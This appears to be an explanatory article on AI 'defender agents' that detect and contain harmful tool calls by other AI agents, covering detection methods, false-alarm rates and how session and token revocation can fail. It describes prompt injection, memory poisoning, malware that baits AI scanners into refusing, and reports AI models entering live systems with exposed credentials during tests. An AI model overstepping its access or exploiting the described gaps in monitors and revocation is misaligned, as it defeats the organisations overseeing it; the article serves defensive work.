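# Defender agents that respond to attacks in real time: ending sessions, replacing keys, patching and setting decoys

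## What is a defender agent, and why let it act without waiting for a person?

A defender agent is an AI system that monitors activity on an organisation's computers and can take defensive actions itself. It usually consists of a language model, a feed of records about what users and programs are doing, and powers the security team has granted it, such as blocking a request, logging a user out or cancelling a password. Older security software also monitors and blocks activity, but it follows rules written in advance, whereas a defender agent interprets the records more as an analyst would and chooses its response case by case. Security teams want such systems partly because attackers now use AI agents too, and partly because organisations have begun to give their own AI agents access to mail, code and customer data, where a mistake or a hijacking can do damage within minutes.

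The parts are easier to see in an invented incident than in a real one, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### An invented incident

A furniture retailer runs an AI agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. At 2:14 one morning, this order agent opens a configuration file that contains the password to the full customer database. It doesn't need that file for its job. Half a minute later, it sends a short request to an internet address that no machine at the retailer has contacted before. At 2:15, it starts reading customer records and sending them to that address in batches of 500, one every twenty seconds.

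The defender agent receives a record of every step. When the file opens, it only notes the event, since engineers' tools read that file all day. The unfamiliar address raises its estimate of the risk. After the third batch, it blocks traffic to the address, logs the order agent out and makes the database reject the old password. Then it pages the on-call engineer with a list of what it saw and did. By the time the engineer opens a laptop at 2:32, 1,500 records have left the company. If the defender agent had only sent the page and waited, more than 25,000 would have left by then.

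A language model on its own produces only text. To do anything else, it writes a request, known as a tool call, and the software around it runs the request and returns the result. The order agent made one tool call to open the file, another to contact the address, and more for each batch of records. Tool calls are a natural place to watch because whatever an agent does to the outside world starts there. But a single call can launch a script that does a thousand things without further tool calls, so a defender agent also needs network and login records.

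The order agent worked inside a session, which is a period of authenticated access by one user, program or agent. To open a session, it presented a credential (a password, key or token that proves identity and grants access). Logging the order agent out ended its session, but anyone who had copied the database password could have opened a new one, so the defender agent also revoked the password, making it invalid before it was due to expire.

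Incident responders divide their work into detection, containment, removal and recovery. Detection includes triage, which means sorting alerts by how likely and how serious an attack is. Containment is any action that stops an attack from spreading, from blocking one call to isolating a machine. At the retailer, the defender agent finished detection and containment within about a minute of the first export. Removal falls to the engineers the next morning, who have to find out why the order agent opened that file and fix the cause. Recovery means changing the database password, putting the order agent back in service and sending letters to 1,500 customers. Removal and recovery can take days or weeks without much further loss if containment holds, but containment has to be fast because stolen records can't be recalled.

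### Three sources of harmful tool calls

The retailer's log would look much the same under three quite different explanations.

An outsider may have broken in and be running their own agent under the retailer's logins. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes a real case, which investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced to a suspected criminal with financial motives. The attacker's agents worked from inside the victim's cloud systems, so their outgoing traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate.

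The agent may instead belong to the retailer and be acting on a stranger's text. A customer's message or a web page can contain instructions that a language model mistakenly follows, which researchers call prompt injection. Coding agents face a similar risk when they fetch other people's software. According to Riley, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780 inserted malicious code into public repositories that AI coding assistants copy, and published tampered versions of the connectors that link AI models to tools. Google also found malware that contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make an AI-based scanner refuse to read the file and so miss the harmful code. A defender agent has to read attackers' material, so it is exposed to the same trick as the agents it guards.

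It is also possible that nobody attacked the retailer. The order agent may have met an obstacle in a legitimate task, looked for a way round it and used a password it found. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when AI models from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) got into live systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of the break-ins took only simple methods, such as logging in with credentials left exposed. The comparison is imperfect, since these were tests of hacking ability and an order agent isn't asked to hack. Still, the models got into other people's systems without an outside attacker sending them there.

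What removal requires depends on the cause. After a break-in, the engineers must close the way in and replace any credentials the intruder could have seen. After a prompt injection, they must find the hostile text, or the agent will read it again in the next session. If the agent overstepped without any instruction, they must narrow its permissions or use a different agent. Containment depends much less on the cause. Blocking the address and ending the session would have stopped the export in all three situations, and a defender agent can do both before anyone knows the cause.

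### What an agent adds to a fixed playbook

Automated response is older than language models. Security teams have for years written playbooks, programs that run a fixed series of steps when a particular alert arrives. For example, if the virus scanner flags a file on a laptop, the playbook cuts the laptop off from the network, opens a ticket and notifies the laptop's owner. Playbooks are fast and cheap, and teams can test them thoroughly because they do the same thing every time.

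They work badly when the evidence is spread over several events, each innocent on its own. If the retailer blocked exports of more than 10,000 records, batches of 500 would still get through. Lowering the limit to 400 would block the accounts department's monthly report, which is a false positive, meaning legitimate activity that a detector marks as an attack. A defender agent can look up the order agent's task, check whether any engineer had recently approved the new address, and weigh the three events together. It can also choose a mild response when the evidence is weak, whereas a playbook offers only the step its writer specified.

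The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent may treat two similar alerts differently on different days, and no team can test every combination of actions in advance. A security team can combine the two approaches by writing and testing the individual actions beforehand, as it would for a playbook, and letting the agent choose only which to run and when.

### How fast attacks have become

The main argument for letting a defender agent act without waiting for a person is that attackers move fast. On 30 November 2026, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued the alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) about software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA listed ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI, and said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies,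 state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's definition uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents", but these tools run on models that anyone can rent or download.

Most of these frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that analysts associated about 46% of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure they had identified worldwide with the ARTEX framework, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI. ARTEX's developer removed the source code from public view on 8 October, after others had copied it more than 12,000 times.

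Google and Mandiant published their own account of these tools on 30 October. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "machine-speed intrusions" and a move by attackers from simple prompting to agents that carry out whole sequences of work. Google's firmest timing comes from its September research on a framework that one attacker improvised from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a campaign to harvest credentials, all in less than six hours. The campaign collected thousands of credentials, and the agents fixed their own errors without an operator.

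The best public figure for ARTEX comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which reports in its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) that a group known as Storm-0940 used it against hundreds of organisations. In some cases, the Centre reports, the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a different China-linked group, which ran ARTEX on DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings that the group went after more than 200 targets in at least 14 countries within 11 days, at over 1,500 commands an hour. The historical ceiling for a person at a keyboard is about 40. At the group's rate, an attacker gets through 250 commands while an alert waits ten minutes in an analyst's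 queue, compared with six or seven for a human intruder. The operator was running several intrusions in parallel, so any single victim probably saw fewer. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine of the organisations.

These are the striking cases, and none of the figures is an average. People also remain involved in the attacks. The operator in the CrowdStrike case gave written instructions at decision points, and the Canadian advisory of November described attacks as not yet fully autonomous, with humans choosing the targets and setting the objectives.

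A well-staffed team that answers alerts within twenty minutes could stop a three-hour intrusion by hand, if it recognised the right alert. But many organisations have no such team at 2:14 in the morning, and outside help has become scarce. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites incident-response firms that had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes an adviser who spent a November weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found the response firms at capacity. The case for automatic containment therefore rests at least as much on the shortage of people as on the speed of the fastest attacks. It is strongest for the last step of an attack, the export or destruction of data, which can take minutes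 even when the earlier steps took hours.

### Old weaknesses, and the risk of acting

CISA believes that only the speed and scale of attacks have changed, and that the frameworks use the same techniques as before against the same vulnerabilities. The agency therefore asks first for ordinary hardening: fewer systems open to the internet, prompt patches, logins that resist phishing, minimal permissions and networks with internal boundaries. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but judged that good standard practice could prevent nearly all of them. A defender agent at the furniture retailer would have had less to do if the order agent had never been able to open the password file.

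The NCSC also noted that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. This helps both human and machine defenders, though the NCSC and the Canadian agency expect that quieter tools may follow.

The same British agency has made the best-known argument against relying on defender agents now. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, observed in September that an attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, but defensive work often has no such signal. Defensive actions also take place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon concluded, as Martin recounts, that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that agentic defence isn't ready to be relied on. Yet the NCSC is also planning a national system, Cyber Shield, in which agents would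 find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention", in the words of Computer Weekly.

Chismon's objection is strongest against actions that are broad or hard to undo. Logging out the order agent by mistake would leave a few customers without an answer until morning, but shutting down the customer database by mistake could close the shop. In an alert for human responders, CISA tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment actions that have been approved and tested in advance. The alert does not propose handing those actions to an AI system. But a defender agent would need a similar list, and drawing it up would let people decide before any attack which actions require a person's approval.

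## How does it tell an attack from ordinary tool calls?

A defender agent has to infer intent from logs. When the furniture retailer's order agent reads 500 customer records at 2:15 in the morning, the defender agent must work out whether the export is for a thief or the accounts department. Designers use four main methods: fixed rules, statistics on past behaviour, checks on whole sequences of calls, and a language model that compares each call with the assigned task.

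### What a monitor records

A monitor often collects its data at a gateway, a program that passes requests from the agent to its tools and carries the results back. For the first export, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Order agent, using the password from the configuration file |
| Tool | Database query |
| Arguments | Customer table, records 1 to 500 |
| Result | 500 names, addresses and phone numbers |
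| Order | Follows the opening of the file and a request to an unfamiliar address |
| Timing | 2:15, twenty seconds before the next batch |

Most of the evidence of an attack is in the text of the tool calls' arguments and results. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on sessions in which an attacker had altered what an agent sent to its tools, what came back, or both. The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.64 with only the tools' names, the length of the replies and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments. With the text of the arguments and results, it scored 0.92, and a simpler model built from decision trees scored 0.975. A company that keeps this text out of its logs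 to protect customers' privacy therefore loses most of the evidence a detector could use. Even with the text, the network caught only 37% of the attacks that changed only the arguments, probably because a wrong file path looks much like a right one.

Some monitors also record where each argument came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) labels every value as coming from the user's request, a trusted source such as a contact list, or text that an outsider could have written. A payment to an account number that appears only in an incoming email then stands out, even if the tool and the amount are normal. However, the agent itself reports these origins, and a hijacked agent may report them wrongly. *AgentSpy* (2026) raises a similar objection to detectors that rely on an agent's own traces, and instead records system calls, which are the requests that running programs make to the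 operating system. This also helps when a single tool call launches a long script, because the script can't open a file or a connection without making system calls.

### Fixed rules

The oldest method is to write down what an agent may or may not do. The monitor compares each call with the list, then allows it, blocks it or raises an alert. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), the standard log-analysis products rely mainly on such rules, thresholds and signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Rules take little computing power, and an engineer can see why one fired.

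*Trident* (2026) applies the idea strictly. It fixes a policy for each task before the agent reads any outside text. If the task is to pay a caterer, the policy might allow one payment, and only to the account listed in the company's vendor records. If an email supplies a different account number, the payment fails because the number came from the email. The agent can make the payment after looking up the caterer in the vendor records, but text from an outsider can't widen its permissions. Calls that the policy doesn't cover go to the user, who is therefore interrupted whenever a task takes an unforeseen turn.

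Rules miss whatever their writers didn't foresee. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared two rule-based or statistical products, Wazuh and OpenSearch, with language models on 75 scenarios from computer activity logs, 51 of them anomalous. Wazuh caught 16 of the 51, OpenSearch caught 13, and a Llama model caught 45. The Llama model also wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios, compared with one for Wazuh and none for OpenSearch. Its false alarm rate of 8% would be too high for any security team to handle on real traffic.

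Like playbooks, rules also have trouble detecting harm spread over several innocent steps. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that keyword conditions on tool calls don't account for multi-step sequences.

### Departures from past behaviour

A statistical detector learns what is usual from history, so nobody has to write the limits by hand. Suppose the order agent normally reads 40 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of 15. The detector calculates a z-score by subtracting the average from the current figure and dividing by the standard deviation, and it raises an alert if the score is above some limit, often 3. The 1,500 records taken in the first minute give a z-score of about 97. A thief who took 30 extra records an hour would score 2 and never trigger the alert, but would have 720 records in a day.

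Engineers often use an isolation forest to weigh several measures at once. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each point. Unusual points take only a few. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) combined an isolation forest with z-scores on synthetic network traffic and found that the pair raised false alarms on periodic traffic. A nightly backup can cause this because it differs from most of the day's traffic, even though it is routine. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) tried isolation forests on agents' action sequences and found that such off-the-shelf methods failed. A neural network trained on the order of the steps did far better, which suggests that much of the evidence is in that order.

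### Checks on the whole sequence

*TrajAD* (2026) argues that a filter that checks calls one at a time will miss errors that exist only in their order, such as endless loops. A sequence-based detector compares the entire run with earlier runs. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, gives one of the more detailed accounts of how to build such a detector.

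TraceAegis begins with gateway logs of normal runs. One of its test agents takes a patient's description of symptoms, looks up keywords, finds the right hospital departments and fetches a checklist from each. An algorithm sorts the tools into levels by how early they appear. Tools that occur in either order share a level, so a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may go to orthopaedics before or after psychiatry. The algorithm then cuts each run into short units that follow the levels. This patient's run becomes one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry. Finally, a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

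TraceAegis immediately flags a new run if it contains a unit that never appeared in the normal logs. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the run's details with the stored conditions. For example, a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar sequence, but it fails this second check because the symptoms don't match the department.

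The researchers tested this on the clinic agent and on a procurement agent for a car manufacturer, generating 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence because of an improper request or a malicious reply from a tool, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong contents. As a baseline, the researchers had five language models look for the anomalies without TraceAegis. The paper gives no false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from its precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall (the share of anomalies caught) and accuracy, which imply a test set with 300 normal runs. Each cell below gives the percentage of abnormal runs caught, then the percentage of normal runs wrongly flagged.

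| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, model alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 76 / 52 | 93 / 36 | 35 / 1 | 71 / 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78 / 2 | 97 / 8 | 49 / 2 | 93 / 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 / 16 | 94 / 16 | 39 / 5 | 86 / 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81 / 12 | 97 / 9 | 75 / 3 | 93 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 / 5 | 96 / 3 | 76 / 4 | 93 / 7 |

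TraceAegis caught more anomalies in all ten comparisons, but false alarms rose in five and fell in four. Its advantage was largest where the sequence looked normal. On procurement runs of that type, DeepSeek-V3 missed 66 of 150 on its own and 20 with TraceAegis. The sorting into levels matters more than the stored conditions. When the researchers removed the levels from the DeepSeek version, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.965 to 0.756. Removing the conditions lowered it by about 0.06.

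Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 crafted disruptions to the agent's sequence of steps. In one of them, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the test the report was meant to cover. The paper gives no count of false alarms from that exercise. Both simulated agents also follow a nearly fixed procedure, which is the easiest case for this method, because a general assistant whose tasks keep changing has no comparable routine to learn.

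*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier detector, TraceAegis, on three public collections of attacked or failing agents. TraceAegis wrongly flagged 3.4% of normal runs. It caught about 95% of the anomalies in two of the collections but only 35% in ATBench, which covers a wider range of attacks. Skynet's own detector turns each run into a graph whose links show which steps supplied input to which others. It learns from 4,494 normal runs alone, sorts them into 150 typical patterns, and flags a new run that is too far from the nearest pattern. Across all three collections, it caught 89% of 808 anomalies and wrongly flagged five of 562 normal runs (0.89%).

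Within ATBench, Skynet was weakest on agents' own mistakes and on instructions hidden in retrieved text, catching about three quarters of each. It did catch every case in AgentErrorBench, which contains only agents' own failures. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, point out that Skynet's normal and abnormal runs came from different sources. Some of its success may therefore reflect differences between datasets. Skynet's speed is a more certain advantage. It can rescore a run after every step, typically within about a tenth of a second, whereas Zavrak's detector needs the finished session. By then, a defender agent can still investigate the theft of 1,500 records, but it is too late to stop it.

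### A language model as judge

The fourth method needs no records from earlier sessions, so it can work from the first day the agent is used. The monitor gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model decides whether the latest action serves that request. If the request is to answer customers' questions about their orders, a capable model can recognize that sending 500 customer records to an unknown address doesn't serve it.

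Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a judge of this type that Meta released. It reads the agent's actions but not the tools' replies, which shields it from hostile text planted in those replies. On recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of normal ones when run with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% and 4%. False-positive rates evidently don't carry over well from one set of tasks to another. On AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, the Claude version flagged 31% of the sessions without an attack, though these included deliberately difficult cases.

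The judge still carried over much better than the detectors the researchers trained. After training on AgentDrift, none of these detectors ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance. One scored 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, but it had largely learned to recognise five fixed phrases in the benchmark's attacks.

Judges miss attacks that stay within the wording of the task. If the order agent may issue refunds, a refund to the wrong customer looks like ordinary work unless the judge is also told where the account number came from. Judges are also slow. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studied agents that wrongly report success, measured about four seconds for a judge call and about one thousandth of a second for a small trained detector. At a million tool calls a day, judging every call would keep 46 judges running all day. Sequeira and Iqbal avoid most of this work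 by running a fast classifier first, then checking a list of approved values, and sending only the undecided calls to a judge. Their system blocked 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed about 95% of normal runs.

### Why most alarms are false

Because attacks are rare, even a detector more accurate than any described so far can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise an average of 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

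The general formula is

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of calls that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate. Here p is 0.00001, so f has to be of about the same size before even half the alarms are right. Raising r from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference. Researchers in intrusion detection have known the problem since 2000 as the base-rate fallacy, but evaluations of agent detectors seldom allow for it. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, yet if 2% of sessions were under attack, it would raise twelve false alarms for every true one.

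TraceAegis and Skynet score whole runs, which helps a little because there are fewer runs than calls. If the company's million calls came in runs of five, TraceAegis's best rate on the clinic agent would still produce about 6,700 false alarms a day, and Skynet's rate about 1,800. Even the 1,010 alarms from the imaginary detector would take 84 hours to review at five minutes each. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe how security analysts facing such workloads become exhausted and can no longer pick out the real attacks.

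The usual remedy is a second check on the flagged calls. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 8.9 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, so about 47% of alarms are now real. An analyst can review them all in an hour and a half, but the system misses one more malicious call a day. A team might accept those odds for ending one session but not for shutting down a database.

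### Checks that fail together

The calculation assumes that the second check dismisses the first detector's mistakes as reliably as it dismisses ordinary calls, which is often untrue. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false alarms come from a new monthly report, and the second check also relies on past behaviour. It keeps all 200, plus 1% of the other 800, so about 4% of the remaining alarms are real attacks instead of 47%. Both checks can also miss the same attack. If they read a log where the attacker's script leaves no entries, neither will detect the script, and nor would a third check on the same log.

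Checks are more useful when they rely on different evidence. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) ran four simulated attacks by AI agents on a shared scientific computing system. A filter on outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of them. Analyzing each agent's statistics separately caught none, because the agents were working together and each looked plausible alone. A system that combined limits on each agent with comparisons between agents caught all four, though four attacks are too few to say how it would do elsewhere. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the scores of a language-model judge and a small detector correlated at only 0.41. Each found failures that the other missed, and a weighted average of their scores ranked cases better than either did alone.

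Running the same judge on a second language model is a weaker safeguard. The two versions of AlignmentCheck agreed on which sessions to flag with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of that agreement comes from both being correct, but a team shouldn't treat their results as independent evidence. A canary credential, a fake password planted so that any use of it raises an alarm, is a better second source because no legitimate task needs it.

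### Why new work looks like an attack

A detector that learns from history can only measure how unfamiliar an action is. When the retailer gives the order agent a new job, such as telling customers about a product recall, the agent shows the same signs an attack would: it uses a new tool, reads many more records than usual and contacts an address that no machine there has contacted before.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect by hiding the names of familiar tools from trained detectors. When every tool was unfamiliar, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for a simple statistical model and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network. More elaborate detectors lost their advantage over the simplest one when roughly half the tools were new. Engineers can correct part of this problem by hiding some tool names at random during training. When the researchers did this, the neural network's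 false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, even with unknown tools.

Varied training data helps too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Skynet's 150 patterns of normal work with a single one, the share of anomalies it caught fell from 95% to 66%. But past runs can't cover a new job, such as next month's recall notice. The defender agent must learn about it from another source, such as a schedule of approved changes. The order agent must not be able to edit that schedule, because if it were hijacked, it could approve its own export.

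## What does ending a session stop, and what does it leave running?

Since detectors make mistakes, a defender agent needs responses of different strengths. All of them leave something running, from the mildest, which refuses a single tool call, to the most severe, which cuts a whole machine off from the network.

### Seven ways to contain an agent

| Action | What stops | What can survive | How to undo it |
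|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | The proposed action | The agent, which may try another route | Allow the next attempt |
| Slow the client | Bulk copying | Any single harmful call | Lift the limit |
| Remove a tool | New calls to that tool | Other routes to the same data | Restore the tool |
| Pause the agent | Its later steps | Calls already under way, and all its credentials | Resume it, checking for repeated steps |
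| Kill the process | The running program | Tokens, child processes, scheduled jobs, sub-agents and saved memory | Restart it, without any unsaved work |
| Revoke the session | New requests under that session | Jobs that a service has already accepted, and other credentials | Log in again |
| Isolate the machine | Most of its network traffic | Programs on the machine, and copies of its tokens elsewhere | Reconnect it |

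A defender agent can refuse a tool call only if it sees the call before it runs. Microsoft has a preview feature for this in Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents. Before an agent uses a tool, the software sends the user's prompt, the recent conversation and the proposed inputs to an outside monitor, which returns "allow" or "block". If no answer arrives within one second, the tool runs, unless an administrator has changed that default. Under the default, a language-model judge that needs four seconds per call would never block anything.

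Slowing the client gives the defender more time to respond. If the defender agent had limited the furniture retailer's order agent to one query every ten minutes after the third batch, 2,000 records would have leaked by 2:32, instead of more than 25,000. But this kind of limit can't stop an attack that needs only one call, such as a command to delete the customer table. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about rate limits in general.

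Removing a tool works only if the surrounding software enforces the removal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of a gateway. The rate of unauthorised calls was between 48.5% and 68.5% when agents had only prompt instructions on which tools to avoid, and zero when the gateway hid those tools.

Pausing an agent does not always stop its other actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in six open-source frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Five can hold a sensitive action until a person approves it. In all five, a second action requested in the same step ran while the first was waiting, so clicking "reject" came too late to prevent the second action. Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause went ahead, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled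 for later steps did.

Similarly, in every framework, at least one type of tool could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Resuming a run can also cause harm in LangGraph, which restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. If the order agent had already issued a refund in that step, the customer could receive it twice. In realistic customer-service tests, models usually made changes one at a time, which kept the approval fault hidden, but injected instructions could trigger it reliably.

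### Why killing a process may not end access

Killing a process stops a program, but other systems still hold records of what that program may do. Many services rely on cryptographically signed tokens. When an agent logs in, an identity service gives it a token that lists its permissions and an expiry time. A database can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the identity service. This is fast, but the database will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if someone withdraws it early.

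Suppose the identity service issues a 60-minute token at 12:00, an intruder copies it, and the defender agent kills the order agent's process at 12:05. The intruder can keep using the copy from another computer until 1:00 unless the database checks for revocation. In those 55 minutes, the intruder could take another 82,500 records at the earlier theft's pace of 1,500 a minute.

Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. According to the AWS Security Blog, role sessions on Amazon Web Services do too, though administrators can extend them to 12 hours. An agent that uses several services typically needs a separate Microsoft token for each, so a defender agent that revokes only the database token may leave the mail token working.

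Other work can continue after the session ends because it doesn't need the original token. The order agent may have started a child process, scheduled a job for 3:00 or handed part of its task to a sub-agent on another machine. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent reserves something at an outside provider and puts a message in a queue. A controller then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the process has exited. All three steps succeed, yet a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

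Zhu and Wang propose ending the agent's authority at a recorded time, after which every service that could act on that authority must refuse new work. The services must also account for messages in transit. In a small test suite, jobs that an agent had already scheduled still took effect after cancellation alone, but services that enforced the new block rejected them. If a provider can't report what it has accepted, the protocol returns "indeterminate" instead of declaring the shutdown complete.

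Saved memory can restart an attack after a successful shutdown. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that a malicious instruction stored in one session could influence a later one without further action by the attacker. Of the two agents in the study, HERMES, which loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, which retrieves memories only when it searches for them. Before restarting the order agent, the retailer's engineers would therefore have to check its memory as well as its code.

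### How to make revocation take effect sooner

Engineers can shorten the 55 minutes in several ways. The table shows how long the copied token could work if the defender agent revoked it at 12:05, assuming a ten-minute download interval.

| Method | Latest possible use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation check | 1:00 | None |
| Five-minute tokens | 12:10 | Twelve renewals an hour |
| Revocation list, downloaded every ten minutes | 12:15 | Out of date between downloads |
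| Check with the issuer on every request | Moments after 12:05 | An extra network trip each time |
| Continuous access evaluation | About 12:20, at Microsoft's longest stated delay | Both the service and the client must support it |
| Enforcement at a gateway | As soon as the gateway applies the block | All traffic must pass through the gateway |

Short token lifetimes are the simplest remedy, because a revoked agent can't renew its token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes. It also proposes checks with the issuer and describes the extra delay as acceptable in most cases. Short lifetimes work more slowly when an agent gets its authority through a chain of other agents, because the revocation has to reach each link. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable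 without removing the risk.

Microsoft instead adopted continuous access evaluation, in which the identity service notifies other services of important changes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates its general release to January 2022. For example, if an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, Microsoft's mail system, Exchange, receives a notice and rejects the account's token even if it hasn't expired. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Guest accounts don't get this fast response, and someone editing a shared document may keep access for longer.

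Because Microsoft no longer relies on expiry to end access, it lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that the extension isn't necessarily good. If a notice failed to reach a service, a token issued at noon could work until 4:00 p.m. the next day, whereas an ordinary one would expire at 1:00 p.m. the same day.

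AWS can't withdraw a temporary credential after issuing it, but it checks the credential's permissions at every request, so an administrator can attach a rule that denies everything to sessions that began before a chosen time. The AWS console sets that time about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the rule is still spreading. The change may take a few minutes to work, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. The rule doesn't affect sessions opened afterwards, so an intruder who can log in again will regain access until someone replaces the stolen secret.

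A gateway can block an agent's calls even while the agent's tokens remain valid. Khan built one that holds each action until it has permission to proceed. It stopped every fault found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't stop a script that connects to the database directly.

A large company may have many gateways, and each one has to receive the revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when some don't. They connected Keycloak, an open-source login server, to two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four gateways. Then they cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so Keycloak recorded it as delivered. But 112 of the 225 test calls went through and changed real files or database rows.

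The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines, and no calls got through when the link worked. The 112 were the calls that the researchers had assigned to the cut-off gateways, so the figure doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. In another test, an AI agent chose its own calls. With the link working, it made 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all. With the link cut, it made 344 calls, which produced 145 changes. A defender agent should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway and check the database for new activity before it tells the on-call engineer that the revoked agent has lost access.

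### Which identity to block

The network address is often the easiest thing to block, but many people may share it. An office of 300 people can send all its traffic through one address, so blocking that address because of one infected laptop cuts off the other 299 people. Microsoft notes that cloud-based proxies can give several companies the same address. In the case Mandiant investigated, the attacker's traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so blocking them could have stopped the victim's own services.

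Blocking a user account avoids that problem, but if the order agent used the customer-service manager's login, the block would also lock the manager out. Microsoft says agents using its identity service most often work under a person's login. Giving the agent a separate identity is safer. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how administrators can stop such an identity from getting new tokens while keeping its records, though other agents and products that depend on it may fail.

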